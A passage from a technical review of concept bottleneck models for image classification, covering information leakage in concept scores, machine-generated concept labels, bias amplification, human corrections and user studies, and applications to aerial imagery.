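This is one reason to use fewer concepts. Another, according to Bénard and colleagues, is that related concepts can compensate for one another in a weighted sum, so irrelevant ones get weights merely because the combination predicts well. Their final predictor is based on decision trees and discards redundant concepts. But Parisini and colleagues found that removing concepts the task needs makes leakage worse, so shortening the list helps only if the remaining concepts are still nearly a complete set.

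### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss requires the "black wing" score to contain enough information to tell whether the wing is black, but nothing in the objective prevents the score from containing other information too. In principle, a single real-valued score could encode the entire image in its digits and still satisfy the concept loss.

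Their remedy is to add a third term to the joint loss. Let z_j be the logit for concept *j*. The term is in essence

γ · Σ_j (z_j − t_j)²,

where t_j is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets how much the term counts. It pulls all images with black wings towards the same value, whatever else they show. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each logit. In the example of the crow and the grackle, the logits are about 0.45 and 0.58, so the noise would drown out the difference between them.

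To test for leakage, they left some properties that help with the task out of the concept list. They then estimated how much the model's internal scores reveal about these hidden properties beyond what the true concepts reveal, as a percentage of the total uncertainty. The next table compares a black-box model, an ordinary joint bottleneck and a bottleneck with the largest γ they tried. The "Robot arm" pictures show an arm holding an object. In both artificial datasets, the task is to name an object's shape.

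| Dataset | Hidden information: black box | Ordinary | Constrained | Task accuracy: black box | Ordinary | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Rendered shapes | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| 50 kinds of animal | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.6 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

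The artificial datasets strongly support the argument. Their concepts are properties such as the object's colour and size, which carry little information about its shape, yet the ordinary bottleneck predicted the shape almost perfectly. The scores also leaked properties that were irrelevant to the task, such as the object's vertical position. The constraint removed both kinds of hidden information, and accuracy fell to 25% and 30%. These figures are probably close to what the concepts alone allow, because models that pass only yes/no values to the final predictor reached 24% and 30%.

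The evidence from photographs is less clear. On the bird and animal photographs, even the black-box model revealed little extra information by this measure, probably because the listed concepts already determine most of the hidden ones. On CIFAR-10, the constrained model still revealed nearly as much as the ordinary one, so the remedy didn't create a true bottleneck. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is still hard when images vary a lot.

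The title of their paper also overstates the case. Models that pass on only yes/no values do have a bottleneck, and the drop to 24% and 30% shows that it works. The criticism does hold for graded scores with the usual loss, and Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with digits shows that it applies to sequential training as well. Concept accuracy is a poor guide to this problem, since on the birds it was 96.3% for the ordinary model and 95.8% for the most constrained one.

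### Do machine labels agree with human labels?

The models discussed so far learned from concept labels that were correct, or at least made by people. When a vision-language model supplies the labels, the scores may be wrong from the start. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with reference labels on three datasets, using the same list of concepts for both. They tested CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Precision is the share of a model's "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of truly present concepts that it finds. The table gives averages in per cent, with precision first.

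| Labelling model | Birds | Celebrity faces | Rendered shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53 / 58 | 58 / 65 | 32 / 30 |
| Grounding DINO | 97 / 90 | 56 / 54 | 18 / 64 |
| LLaVA | 92 / 66 | 69 / 67 | 13 / 13 |

Agreement was high only for Grounding DINO on the birds, and that score may overstate how well it detects the concepts. The reference labels for the birds are the same for every photograph of a species. If Debole and colleagues followed VLG-CBM in searching each photograph only for its class's concepts, part of the agreement would have come from the class name. Grounding DINO did much worse on the faces, where each photograph has its own labels.

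Debole and colleagues suspect that the models did poorly on rendered shapes because artificial pictures are too unlike the photographs in their training data. The poor results probably don't mean that the models never learned what "red" is. The models tested were also fairly small, because larger ones take a lot of computation to run on every training image, and current models may well label more accurately.

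Bad labels did not always lead to bad predictions. On the rendered shapes, the task was to detect a red pill. The label-free model scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, almost as high as the 0.99 of an ordinary bottleneck trained on true labels. On their measure of how well the scores match the true concepts, it got 0.31, compared with 0.99. (Several of their values lie below 0.5, which guessing would normally give on this measure, so the ranking of the models is more informative than the values themselves.)

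To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues started with the concepts most weakly related to the target and added the others one by one. At each step, they trained one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's concept scores. If the scores predict the target better than the labels do, they must contain information that the labels lack. For the face images, where the target was the person's gender, the average surplus on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.41 for the ordinary bottleneck, 0.53 for the label-free model and 0.92 for VLG-CBM.

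On the birds, the surplus was only 0.10 for the ordinary bottleneck and 0.01 for the label-free model. The label-free scores matched the true concepts much less closely than the ordinary model's did, so their smaller surplus doesn't show that they are right. With enough true bird labels, the labels alone identify the species, which leaves little room for any scores to do better.

### Can a bottleneck reduce gender bias?

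If each concept score measured only the concept it was named for, a bottleneck could keep a model from using a person's gender. A classifier that decides whether someone is cooking would receive scores for "a stove" and "an oven", but no information about the person's face. In March 2026, Tong, Salaun and colleagues tested this idea in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, using 20,792 photographs of people doing 200 activities. They used a version of the label-free method with CLIP scores for up to 1,976 concepts, most of them objects or places.

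The researchers measured how well a person's gender can be guessed from the activity that the model predicts. Some activities are more common among the men or the women in the photographs, so even the true activities allow some guessing. To account for this, the researchers added random errors to the true activities until they were only as accurate as the model's predictions, measured how well gender can be guessed from them, and subtracted that result. The difference is bias amplification, the bias that the model adds to what is already in the data.

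| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Black box on CLIP's output | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Black box, debiased | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Bottleneck, sparse weights | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Bottleneck, strongest scores only | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Bottleneck, strongest scores only, debiased | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The ordinary sparse bottleneck lowered bias amplification by only half a point, perhaps because it still used many small contributions, which can carry information about gender. For one photograph of someone frying food, the largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", but 332 concepts contributed in all. When Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25, the prediction changed from "frying" to "cooking", so the many small contributions had determined which of the two the model predicted.

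To find gender-biased concepts, the researchers trained the bottleneck to predict gender and looked at the largest weights. The top ten concepts for men included "clay" as well as "a necktie", and those for women included "a mixer" as well as "a blouse". Removing the concepts they identified as biased and retraining the model did not reduce its bias. They suspect that the new weights still captured gender information from the remaining concepts. Setting the scores of 50 concepts identified as biased to zero without retraining lowered bias amplification by 0.5 points and accuracy by about 0.6 points.

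Keeping only the strongest scores for each image and setting the rest to zero worked better. This version came close to the black box's accuracy when it kept 1,000 scores per image, which is far too many for anyone to read. With 30 scores, its accuracy was 37.5%.

The largest improvement came from adversarial debiasing, in which a second model predicts the person's gender from the main model's output, and training penalises the main model when the prediction is correct. This method requires gender labels. Combined with the filter, it reduced bias amplification by 28% compared with the plain black box. Compared with the debiased black box, which is the fairer comparison, the reduction was about 13%, with nearly the same accuracy. These results come from a single dataset, but they show that a model can be unfair even when the names of its concepts are harmless.

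### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept sets are rarely complete, so a model that uses only the named concepts will often be too inaccurate to be useful. In a test with only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified the right species in 47.6% of the photographs. A model with the same concepts and 500 more unnamed numbers reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as good as the bottleneck's.

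The proposal is to allow what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage, in which the extra information makes up for what the concepts leave out. The information about each concept must also stay in a known part of the model, separate from the extra information, so that a person can change it without affecting the rest. To encourage this, training includes an additional loss, the error in predicting the target after all concepts have been set to their true values.

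Espinosa Zarlenga then compared which five concepts had the largest weights for each species in the leaky model and in the independently trained one. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting values. Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0. The leaky model therefore seems to use the named concepts in much the same way as the independently trained one.

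However, the comparison leaves out the combined effect of the 500 unnamed numbers. They account for most or all of the 26-point gain in accuracy, so the explanation omits the deciding evidence for many of the photographs that only the leaky model gets right. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that a strict model with an incomplete concept set can't offer a fuller one and makes more mistakes.

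This is a good argument for someone who needs only an accurate prediction, although a black-box model would serve them equally well. It is weaker for someone who has to check or correct the model. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local tissue sample, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept covers, so the "tumour grade" score may come to carry that information. A clinician who corrects the grade would then also change the hidden information about spread, and the new recommendation could be wrong without anyone being able to see why.

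This case fails Espinosa Zarlenga's second condition, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. They differ more over leakage between concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts controlled leakage about the target when the concepts are incomplete, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. Parisini and colleagues note that it can protect the prediction, because if the model gets one concept wrong, the same information may still reach the final predictor through another score. But this leakage also means that the score for "black throat" is partly a score for "black wing".

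If a model needs information beyond the named concepts, it is better to keep it in separate numbers that are not given concept names. Researchers can then replace those numbers and count how many predictions change, as Debot and Marra do for side channels. They cannot do this when the information is hidden in small differences in a concept's score, such as 0.61 versus 0.64.

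## What can a person do with a concept explanation?

A person can read a concept explanation, test it by changing a score, or correct a score that is wrong. Reading it requires only the scores and their weights. Correcting a score also requires that the score measures the concept it is named after and that the person judges that concept more accurately than the model does.

### Reading the scores

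Someone who only wants to read concepts could keep a black-box model and recover them with linear probes, but the probes that Koh and colleagues trained were less accurate than their bottleneck models. On the birds, the probes had an error rate of 9%, against 3% for the bottleneck models. These rates make the probes look better than they are, because most concepts are absent from most birds and every correct "absent" counts as a success. On F1, which ignores correct absences, the probes scored 0.77 and the bottleneck models 0.92. The researchers also probed a network meant to have interpretable internal numbers without concept labels, but on the x-rays those probes did no better.

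Concepts recovered after training also depend on the images used to recover them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier twice, using two collections of images with concept labels. For each collection, they fitted a weighted sum of the labelled concepts to imitate the classifier's answers. The top concepts for "corn field" were "field", "plant" and "sky" with the first collection, and "tire", "sky" and "dog" with the second. Because the classifier was the same, a reader of the second explanation would have learned something about the image collection. In a bottleneck model, the weights are part of the model, so the explanation can't vary in this way after training.

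Ramaswamy and colleagues raise another doubt, and this one does apply to bottlenecks. They trained simple classifiers on a general-purpose network's output and found that the bird concepts were much harder to learn than the species. If "black wing" is harder to detect than "crow", the network probably didn't recognise the crow by first detecting its wing. This fits the evidence that models trained on the species labels recognise the species first.

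A reader can also take in only a limited amount of information. In the same paper, 125 people recruited online looked at photographs of scenes and ticked the concepts they could see in each. A program then added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each of four possible classes. The last column below shows how often the class with the highest sum matched the classifier's prediction. Random choice would match it 25% of the time. A comparison group saw example images of each class instead of concepts and guessed the class.

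| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Classifier's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

With longer lists, participants took more time and were worse at recognizing the concepts, and they were no better at predicting the answer. Even the short list was barely better than the example images. When participants could choose between simpler explanations and ones that matched the classifier more often, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. The usual bird model has 112 concepts, and some label-free models have thousands.

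### Testing the model by changing a score

A person can intervene on a concept's score to see how the prediction changes. In the invented highway example, lowering the score for lane markings from 0.9 to 0 removes their contribution of 2.7. The sum falls from 2.3 to −0.4 and the probability from 0.91 to about 0.40, so the model no longer classifies the image as a highway.

The same calculation for every concept gives these probabilities:

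| Concept | Score | Probability of a highway if set to 0 | If set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| On-ramps | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Vegetation | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.29 |

Vegetation made the smallest contribution to the original answer, but the test shows that it could change the answer most. If the model missed vegetation in the image, its answer is probably wrong.

As with the knees, these numbers describe the model rather than the world. They also don't show what the model would predict from a new photograph taken after workers painted over the lane markings, because the missing markings could also change the on-ramp score. Testing that requires changing the image, as researchers do when they erase parts of satellite images.

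The test is less informative for models with concept embeddings or another side channel, because an intervention leaves that channel unchanged. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models that rarely bypass the bottleneck gain more from correct concept values and lose more from incorrect ones. A clear drop in performance after incorrect values is therefore a good sign in a test, although it also means that mistaken interventions do more harm in use.

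Another check is whether the concept names matter. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises the scores of the concepts present in each image, then repeats the experiment with the names shuffled among the scores, so that the same number of scores go up but usually the wrong ones. The improvement depended on matching names to scores correctly. The same control would help interpret the gains that Cagliyan and colleagues got by adding phrases to captions.

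### Correcting mistakes

A radiologist might notice that a bone spur reported by the model is only a flaw in the x-ray, and correct the model's score for it. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's concept scores with the values recorded in the dataset. For knee x-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order chosen using held-out x-rays. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error in the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

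Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, while the grade is a consensus reading. Koh and colleagues take this to suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they say only studies with people could establish it.

The independently trained model gained the most from having its concepts corrected. It started out slightly worse than the others but was best once all ten concepts were correct, because its final predictor had learned from true concept values. A joint model with λ = 0.01, which gave the concepts very little weight in training, got slightly worse when the true values replaced its concept scores. Those scores had drifted away from the concepts, and the final predictor relied on the other information they contained, a problem called leakage.

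Correcting a concept is more complicated in the bird models, because the sequential and joint versions pass logits to the final predictor. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so the researchers used the 95th percentile of the concept's training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". If 95% of the training photographs have a "black wing" logit below 3, for example, correcting the concept to "present" sets its logit to 3.

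This rule may work badly for rare concepts. Some of the 112 concepts occur in only about ten of the 200 species, or roughly 5% of the photographs. For these, the 95th percentile lies near the border between absent and present, so setting a concept to that value may barely mark it as present. Koh and colleagues suspect that the rule partly explains why the independent model, which doesn't need it, again gained most from corrections. A joint model that passes probabilities also responded better to corrections than the one that passes logits, although it was less accurate before correction.

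The simulated expert on birds corrected related concepts together, with the 112 concepts sorted into 28 groups. For example, one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept. The researchers skipped any part of the bird that the photograph didn't show. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after the expert had corrected several groups. The researchers call these results optimistic because the expert never makes a mistake and all birds of a species have the same concept labels.

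### Choosing which concept to check

Koh and colleagues corrected the bird concepts in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the photograph. An expert's time is expensive, and Shin and colleagues compared several rules for using it better. The highway example shows how much the rules can differ:

- The uncertainty rule picks the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. This is on-ramps, at 0.7.
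- The contribution rule picks the concept with the largest effect on the current answer. This is lane markings, at 2.7.
- The expected-change rule considers both possible answers from the expert, weighted by how probable the model makes them. It picks vegetation, because there is a 20% chance that the expert will report some and the probability of a highway will fall to 0.29.

A fourth rule picks the concept whose true value should make the final prediction most certain. Shin and colleagues also tested picking concepts at random and picking the concept whose predicted score is furthest from its true value. This last rule did very well, but nobody can use it in practice because it requires knowing the true values beforehand.

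On the bird images, the uncertainty rule halved the error with 12 corrections, compared with 43 for random choice. When each question covered a group of related concepts, the uncertainty rule needed 7 groups and random choice needed 11. On photographs of skin disease, the expected-change rule did best, but its advantage over random choice was smaller. For 112 concepts, that rule has to run the final predictor 226 times for each image. These runs take little computation when the final predictor is a weighted sum, and an expert's time will nearly always cost more.

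Chauhan and colleagues combine several considerations in one score. For concept *i*, it is

α · U_i + β · I_i − γ · q_i,

where U_i is the model's uncertainty about the concept, I_i is the expected effect of the true value on the probability of the current answer, and q_i is the cost of asking. They tune the weights α, β and γ on held-out images. After each answer, the system recomputes the scores and asks about the concept that now ranks highest, until the budget runs out.

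The cost term matters when different people can answer different questions. On a chest x-ray, a layperson can recognise a support device, but recognising an enlarged heart requires a nurse or physician, and some findings require a radiologist. With five questions per image, the method improved accuracy by 5–10% over competing methods on images of birds, chests and knees.

These rules rank concepts one at a time, but a final predictor may respond to a combination. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) train a set of small decision trees on yes/no concepts to imitate the final predictor. Each path through a tree involves at most three concepts. For a given image, the method finds the paths that apply and ranks them by how unevenly they affect the classes. The person then checks the concepts on the highest-ranked paths.

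Before any correction, the trees were less accurate than the weighted sum they replaced (75.9% against 79.8% on the birds). They became more accurate once a simulated person had checked three paths, or up to nine concepts. On the birds with shuffled backgrounds, one path was enough. Part of this advantage comes from the yes/no values, because corrections to the weighted sum still used percentiles.

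Shen and colleagues also describe a model that predicted five stars for a restaurant review whose author had given four and complained mildly about loud music. The model had put too much weight on "customer expectations", a concept that the review didn't contain. Only the tree method flagged that concept for checking, and correcting it gave the right rating.

### Passing a correction on to related concepts

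In an ordinary bottleneck model, a correction changes only one concept's score, so a person has to correct related concepts such as "black crown" and "black throat" separately.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace the separate logits with a joint normal distribution. For each image, the network predicts an average value for every logit, μ_i, and a covariance for every pair, Σ_ij, which says how strongly two logits vary together. When a person sets logit *i* to a new value z_i, the expected value of logit *j* becomes

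μ_j + (Σ_ij / Σ_ii) · (z_i − μ_i).

Suppose the average logit is −1 for "black crown" and −0.5 for "black throat", the variance of the crown logit is 4, and the covariance between the two logits is 3. If a person corrects the crown logit to 3, the throat logit rises to −0.5 + (3/4) · 4 = 2.5, and the probability of a black throat rises from 0.38 to 0.92. A mistaken answer about the crown would change the throat logit in the same way.

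With 112 concepts, the network has to predict more than 6,000 different variances and covariances for each image. Park avoids this by using the hidden classes described earlier. The update after each answer is exact, and the computation it requires grows only with the number of hidden classes.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a separate network that learns to update all the concepts after one is corrected. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the joint distribution over the concepts to include unnamed variables, which hold information the concepts leave out. Correcting "bone spur" can then also change these variables, which would otherwise still reflect the old score.

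### Corrections by people who make mistakes

It is hard to tell why a correction fails on a real dataset, because the concept labels are noisy and nobody knows whether the list of concepts is complete. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses data generated from known rules. In one task, models sort pictures of robots into two invented types, "Glorps" and "Drents", by body parts such as the shape of the feet. An expert could check each part by looking, but couldn't easily tell the robot's type.

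The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck model with three sets of concepts. The first holds exactly the concepts in the rule. The second holds concepts a person might list after seeing a sample of robots, and lacks four of the ten foot shapes. The third is the second set with labels from CLIP. The "fallible expert" is a simulation that labels each concept correctly 80% of the time. A black-box model reached 88%.

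| Concepts | No correction | One, true value | All, true values | One, fallible expert | All, fallible expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Listed from a sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| Same list, CLIP labels | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% | 57.6% | 52.3% |

When the model used the right concepts, correcting a single one was enough for it to outperform the black box. The model could not detect whether a robot had knees, and asking about the knees solved most of the problem. The fallible expert also helped, but less with each additional concept checked. After the first few concepts, the expert's answers presumably replaced correct scores with wrong ones.

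With the incomplete list, the model performed worse than the black box even when every concept was correct, because correcting the listed concepts cannot add a missing one, such as foot shape. Three more complex designs, including concept embeddings, also did not outperform the black box with this list.

In the last row, using the true concept values made the model much less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own scores to yes or no and passed those to the final predictor instead. Rounding didn't change any of the model's concept judgements, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The final predictor had relied on leakage, which any intervention removes.

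The average accuracy of the person or program making the corrections can also mislead, because the corrector needs to be accurate on the concepts that the bottleneck model gets wrong. A language model and the simulated expert both judged about 80% of the concepts correctly, but the language model achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the expert achieved 42%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on the knees, where help was needed most.

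The second task is to check completed Sudoku boards. Each of the 27 concepts is whether a particular row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. A model may leave a board to a person when its prediction is uncertain, but it must be right on 99% of the boards it decides. The bottleneck model decided 80% of the boards, and the black box decided 3%. The bottleneck model had an advantage because it was trained with labels for the 27 concepts, while the black box had to learn the whole rule from boards labelled only as valid or invalid.

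Checking concepts on the remaining boards also takes work, so Skirzyński and colleagues measure the work saved as the share of boards the model decides minus the average share of concepts a person checks. With up to three checks per uncertain board, the saving rose slightly, from 79.8% to 81.9%. When people checked all 27 concepts on those boards, the model decided more of them, but the saving fell to 74.5%.

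### Do people make better decisions?

The simulations assume that someone notices a wrong concept and corrects it. Bogani and colleagues tested this with 705 people in two experiments. In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right, and received one of four kinds of support. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

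| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| The model's answer | 81 | 79 |
| The answer and six concepts | 83 | 82 |
| The answer and six concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

People did better with concepts than with no support, but overall the gain over seeing only the model's answer was too small to distinguish from chance. They also did only slightly better than the model, which was right on 80% of the items.

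The concepts did help in one important case, when the model misjudged an email. People who saw its concepts were still right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. The concepts seem to have given people a reason to doubt the model.

About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than with the model's answer alone, though only just (p = 0.049). The people who used the feature may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because excluding the same kind of people made no difference in the email task.

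With the sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. They left the other two thirds of the errors in place, although the researchers had chosen photographs in which every concept was clearly visible. With the emails, where the concepts are more subjective, changing them did not improve accuracy. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks help when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actively use them.

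Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, ran a smaller study with 12 dermatology doctors and trainees. Each diagnosed skin conditions in ten photographs with the help of a model that was right on 70% of them. Seven participants made 93 changes to the concept scores, but only 14 of these changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes generally made the concept scores more accurate but not the diagnoses, which suggests that the model weighted the concepts differently from the doctors.

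The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 66% of the images where they changed a concept and on 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that changing concepts helps people trust a model only as much as it deserves. But doctors may change concepts mainly when they already disagree with the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern. Accuracy was almost the same for participants who made changes (78.6%) and those who didn't (78.0%).

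The same researchers had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing concepts improved their choice of moves compared with seeing the advice alone. Being able to change the concepts didn't significantly improve their choices further, and it made people follow the advice more often, sometimes when they shouldn't have.

### Having models rate the explanations

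Because user studies are slow, *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) used other AI models to rate concept explanations. The researchers first collected 2,700 human judgements as a reference. Participants, mostly students, saw an image, its true class, and the predictions of two bottleneck models, each with up to five top concepts. They chose the more useful explanation or declared a tie. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons, and all three agreed on only 31% of them.

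Five small open-weight models that accept images and text then rated each explanation from 1 to 9, and the researchers summed the ratings. Where most people preferred one explanation, that explanation also had the higher total 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 83.3% where people were unanimous. With ties included, agreement was 56.9%, compared with 35% expected by chance. These figures may be slightly too high, because Karadag and colleagues tried several scales and ways of combining the ratings, then kept the one that agreed best with the same human judgements.

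The ratings measure something different from accuracy. Of the five models tested on 100 ImageNet classes, V2C-CBM had the highest accuracy, 84.1%, but the lowest rating, 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The caption bottleneck had the highest rating, 0.74, with 75.1% accuracy. An independent check would be useful because the human judgements did not cover the caption bottleneck, and three of its designers also worked on the benchmark.

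The people and the rating models assessed whether the explanation looked convincing for the image. They could not determine whether the concepts had produced the prediction in the way they appeared to. A model that recognises a crow first and then lists typical crow features would still be rated highly. The benchmark can therefore identify explanations that people find poor, but a high rating is no evidence against leakage.

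### Concepts in a safety argument

A system's developers can also use concepts, before anyone relies on its predictions. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) proposes using them in the safety case for a car that recognises traffic signs. Car makers have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This is difficult for a black-box network, because its specification may contain little more than "recognise roadwork signs".

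In their example, a roadwork sign on a highway makes the car hand control back to the driver. The researchers describe 43 kinds of German traffic sign using 43 concepts, grouped into main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. The specification can then describe a roadwork sign as white and triangular, with a construction symbol. Developers can test each concept separately, and if the car misses a sign, they can find out which concept failed.

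The proposal depends on each score measuring the concept it is named after. Every roadwork sign has the same concept labels, so the network could recognise the whole sign first and derive the scores from that, as with the birds. Developers could check for this by changing only the shape of the sign in test images.

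## How do concepts explain scenes and objects seen from above?

Most of the concepts discussed so far describe things seen from the side. A camera on an aircraft or satellite usually looks down, so it records roofs, outlines, textures and shadows but misses shop fronts, doors and the number of floors. Objects in these images can point in any direction, as parked aircraft do, and many are tiny. Much of the evidence for what they are therefore comes from their surroundings. A white smudge is probably a car if it is on a road and a boat if it is on water.

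Vision-language models also perform less well on images taken from above. Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, quote CLIP's designers, who called the model "quite weak" on two standard collections of overhead images, EuroSAT and RESISC45. Such models recognise an image's general content better than its parts, but a concept bottleneck often needs the parts. The two collections don't test the recognition of parts much, because many of their classes, such as forests or baseball fields, can be recognised without it.

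Researchers have mostly explained models for overhead images with heatmaps. *Opening the Black-Box* (2024) systematically reviews 36 papers on land-cover mapping. Most use convolutional networks, for which researchers favour Grad-CAM and related methods. *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023) cites a finding that Grad-CAM may fail to locate several target objects in one overhead image, which is a serious drawback because such images usually contain many things.

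### Several scenes in one image

An aerial image of a town might show houses, a parking lot and a river. Most earlier models were built for images of a single scene, as Hua, Mou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Aerial Scene Understanding in The Wild*. They collected 3,923 images from Google Earth, with ground sampling distances of 0.3 to 0.6 metres, and marked which of 24 kinds of scene each one contains. The marking took about 20 seconds per image, ten times as long as assigning a single scene.

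To reduce the labelling needed, one study trained a network mainly on existing images of single scenes. The network turned each image into a list of numbers, and the average of the lists for all beach images, for example, became the prototype for beaches. The network then identified the scenes in a new image by comparing it with every prototype. This last step needed only 90 or 120 labelled images with several scenes.

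PCINet (Hua, Zhu and Li, 2024) adds concepts to this design. The researchers told the language model GPT-3.5 that it was a remote-sensing expert and asked for ten keywords describing a soccer field "from the nadir view" (from straight above). The answer included "green playing surface" and "white boundary lines", but also "goalposts" and "corner flags", which images this coarse can barely show. People then removed highly irrelevant concepts.

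A vision-language model allows the image to be compared with the concept phrases. PCINet calculates their similarities and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. A share is harder to interpret than an ordinary concept score because it also depends on how well the other concepts fit. If two concepts fit an image equally well and no others fit, each gets about 0.5. If four do, each gets about 0.25, although the evidence for any one of them may be just as strong. This is awkward for images that contain several scenes and therefore many concepts.

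PCINet is not a strict bottleneck because its final layer combines the concept matches with the prototype matches, and the prototypes act as a side channel. A close match with the "residential" prototype shows that the image resembles other residential areas, but not which properties they share.

*PCINet* reports better performance than earlier work but gives no scores, so it's unclear how much the concepts help. The 2021 network, which has prototypes but no concepts, reached an average F1 of 60.1% on a version of the task with 16 kinds of scene and 57.4% on one with 20. The same image networks without prototypes reached 52.0% and 54.7%. Any benefit from the concepts would have to be in addition to this gain from prototypes.

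### Concept labels for each aerial image

Some of the uncertainty about concepts comes from a lack of labels to check them against. *WHU-RS19 ABZSL* (Balestra, Paolanti and Pierdicca, 2025) provides such labels for 1,005 aerial images of 19 kinds of scene. Six specialists in geographic information systems recorded which of 38 properties each image shows: 19 objects such as roads and docks, 11 colours, and 8 geometric patterns such as rectangles and curves. They labelled each image separately, so two images of ports can have different labels, unlike two images of crows in the usual version of the bird data.

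Balestra and colleagues trained five networks to predict the properties. The networks' average F1 scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.76. The best network scored 0.98 for soil and 0.95 for trees, but 0.65 for houses, 0.07 for triangles and 0 for orange and ochre. Scores were generally lowest for rare properties, and these scores depend on very few examples because the test set had only 303 images.

The researchers checked the labels by comparing them with the best network's predictions and found substantial agreement for most properties. This is weak evidence of quality, because the network had learned from the same annotators and would repeat any mistakes they made consistently. The comparison also doesn't show how often two people would agree about an image. The researchers didn't train a concept bottleneck model on the labels, so it is still unknown how well these 38 properties can identify a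 scene.

### Why a weighted sum fits badly

Bénard and colleagues use CLIP to score concepts without concept labels, then rescale the scores to between 0 and 1. Their Hoeffding concept bottleneck model replaces the usual weighted sum with a curve for each concept.

A CLIP score for "on-ramps" varies even among images that have none, because some fit the phrase slightly better than others. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 might therefore mean nothing, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 might mean that the image shows ramps. Bénard and colleagues found that a concept's effect on the logit of a class typically stays flat, changes steeply around a threshold, and then flattens out. A weighted sum can't represent this shape because it adds the same amount for every equal step in the score. Yes/no scores can represent the threshold but not the gradual change around it.

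A simulation in the same paper shows how this poor fit can bring irrelevant concepts into an explanation. Only one concept affects the class, and its score, *a*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The class logit is 0 when *a* is below 0.5 and 10(*a* − 0.5) above that. A second score, *b*, has no effect of its own on the class and equals 1 − 2*a* when *a* is below 0.5 and 0 above that.

A weighted sum of *a* alone explains about 80% of the variance in the logit. But apart from some random noise, the logit is exactly

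10*a* + 5*b* − 5.

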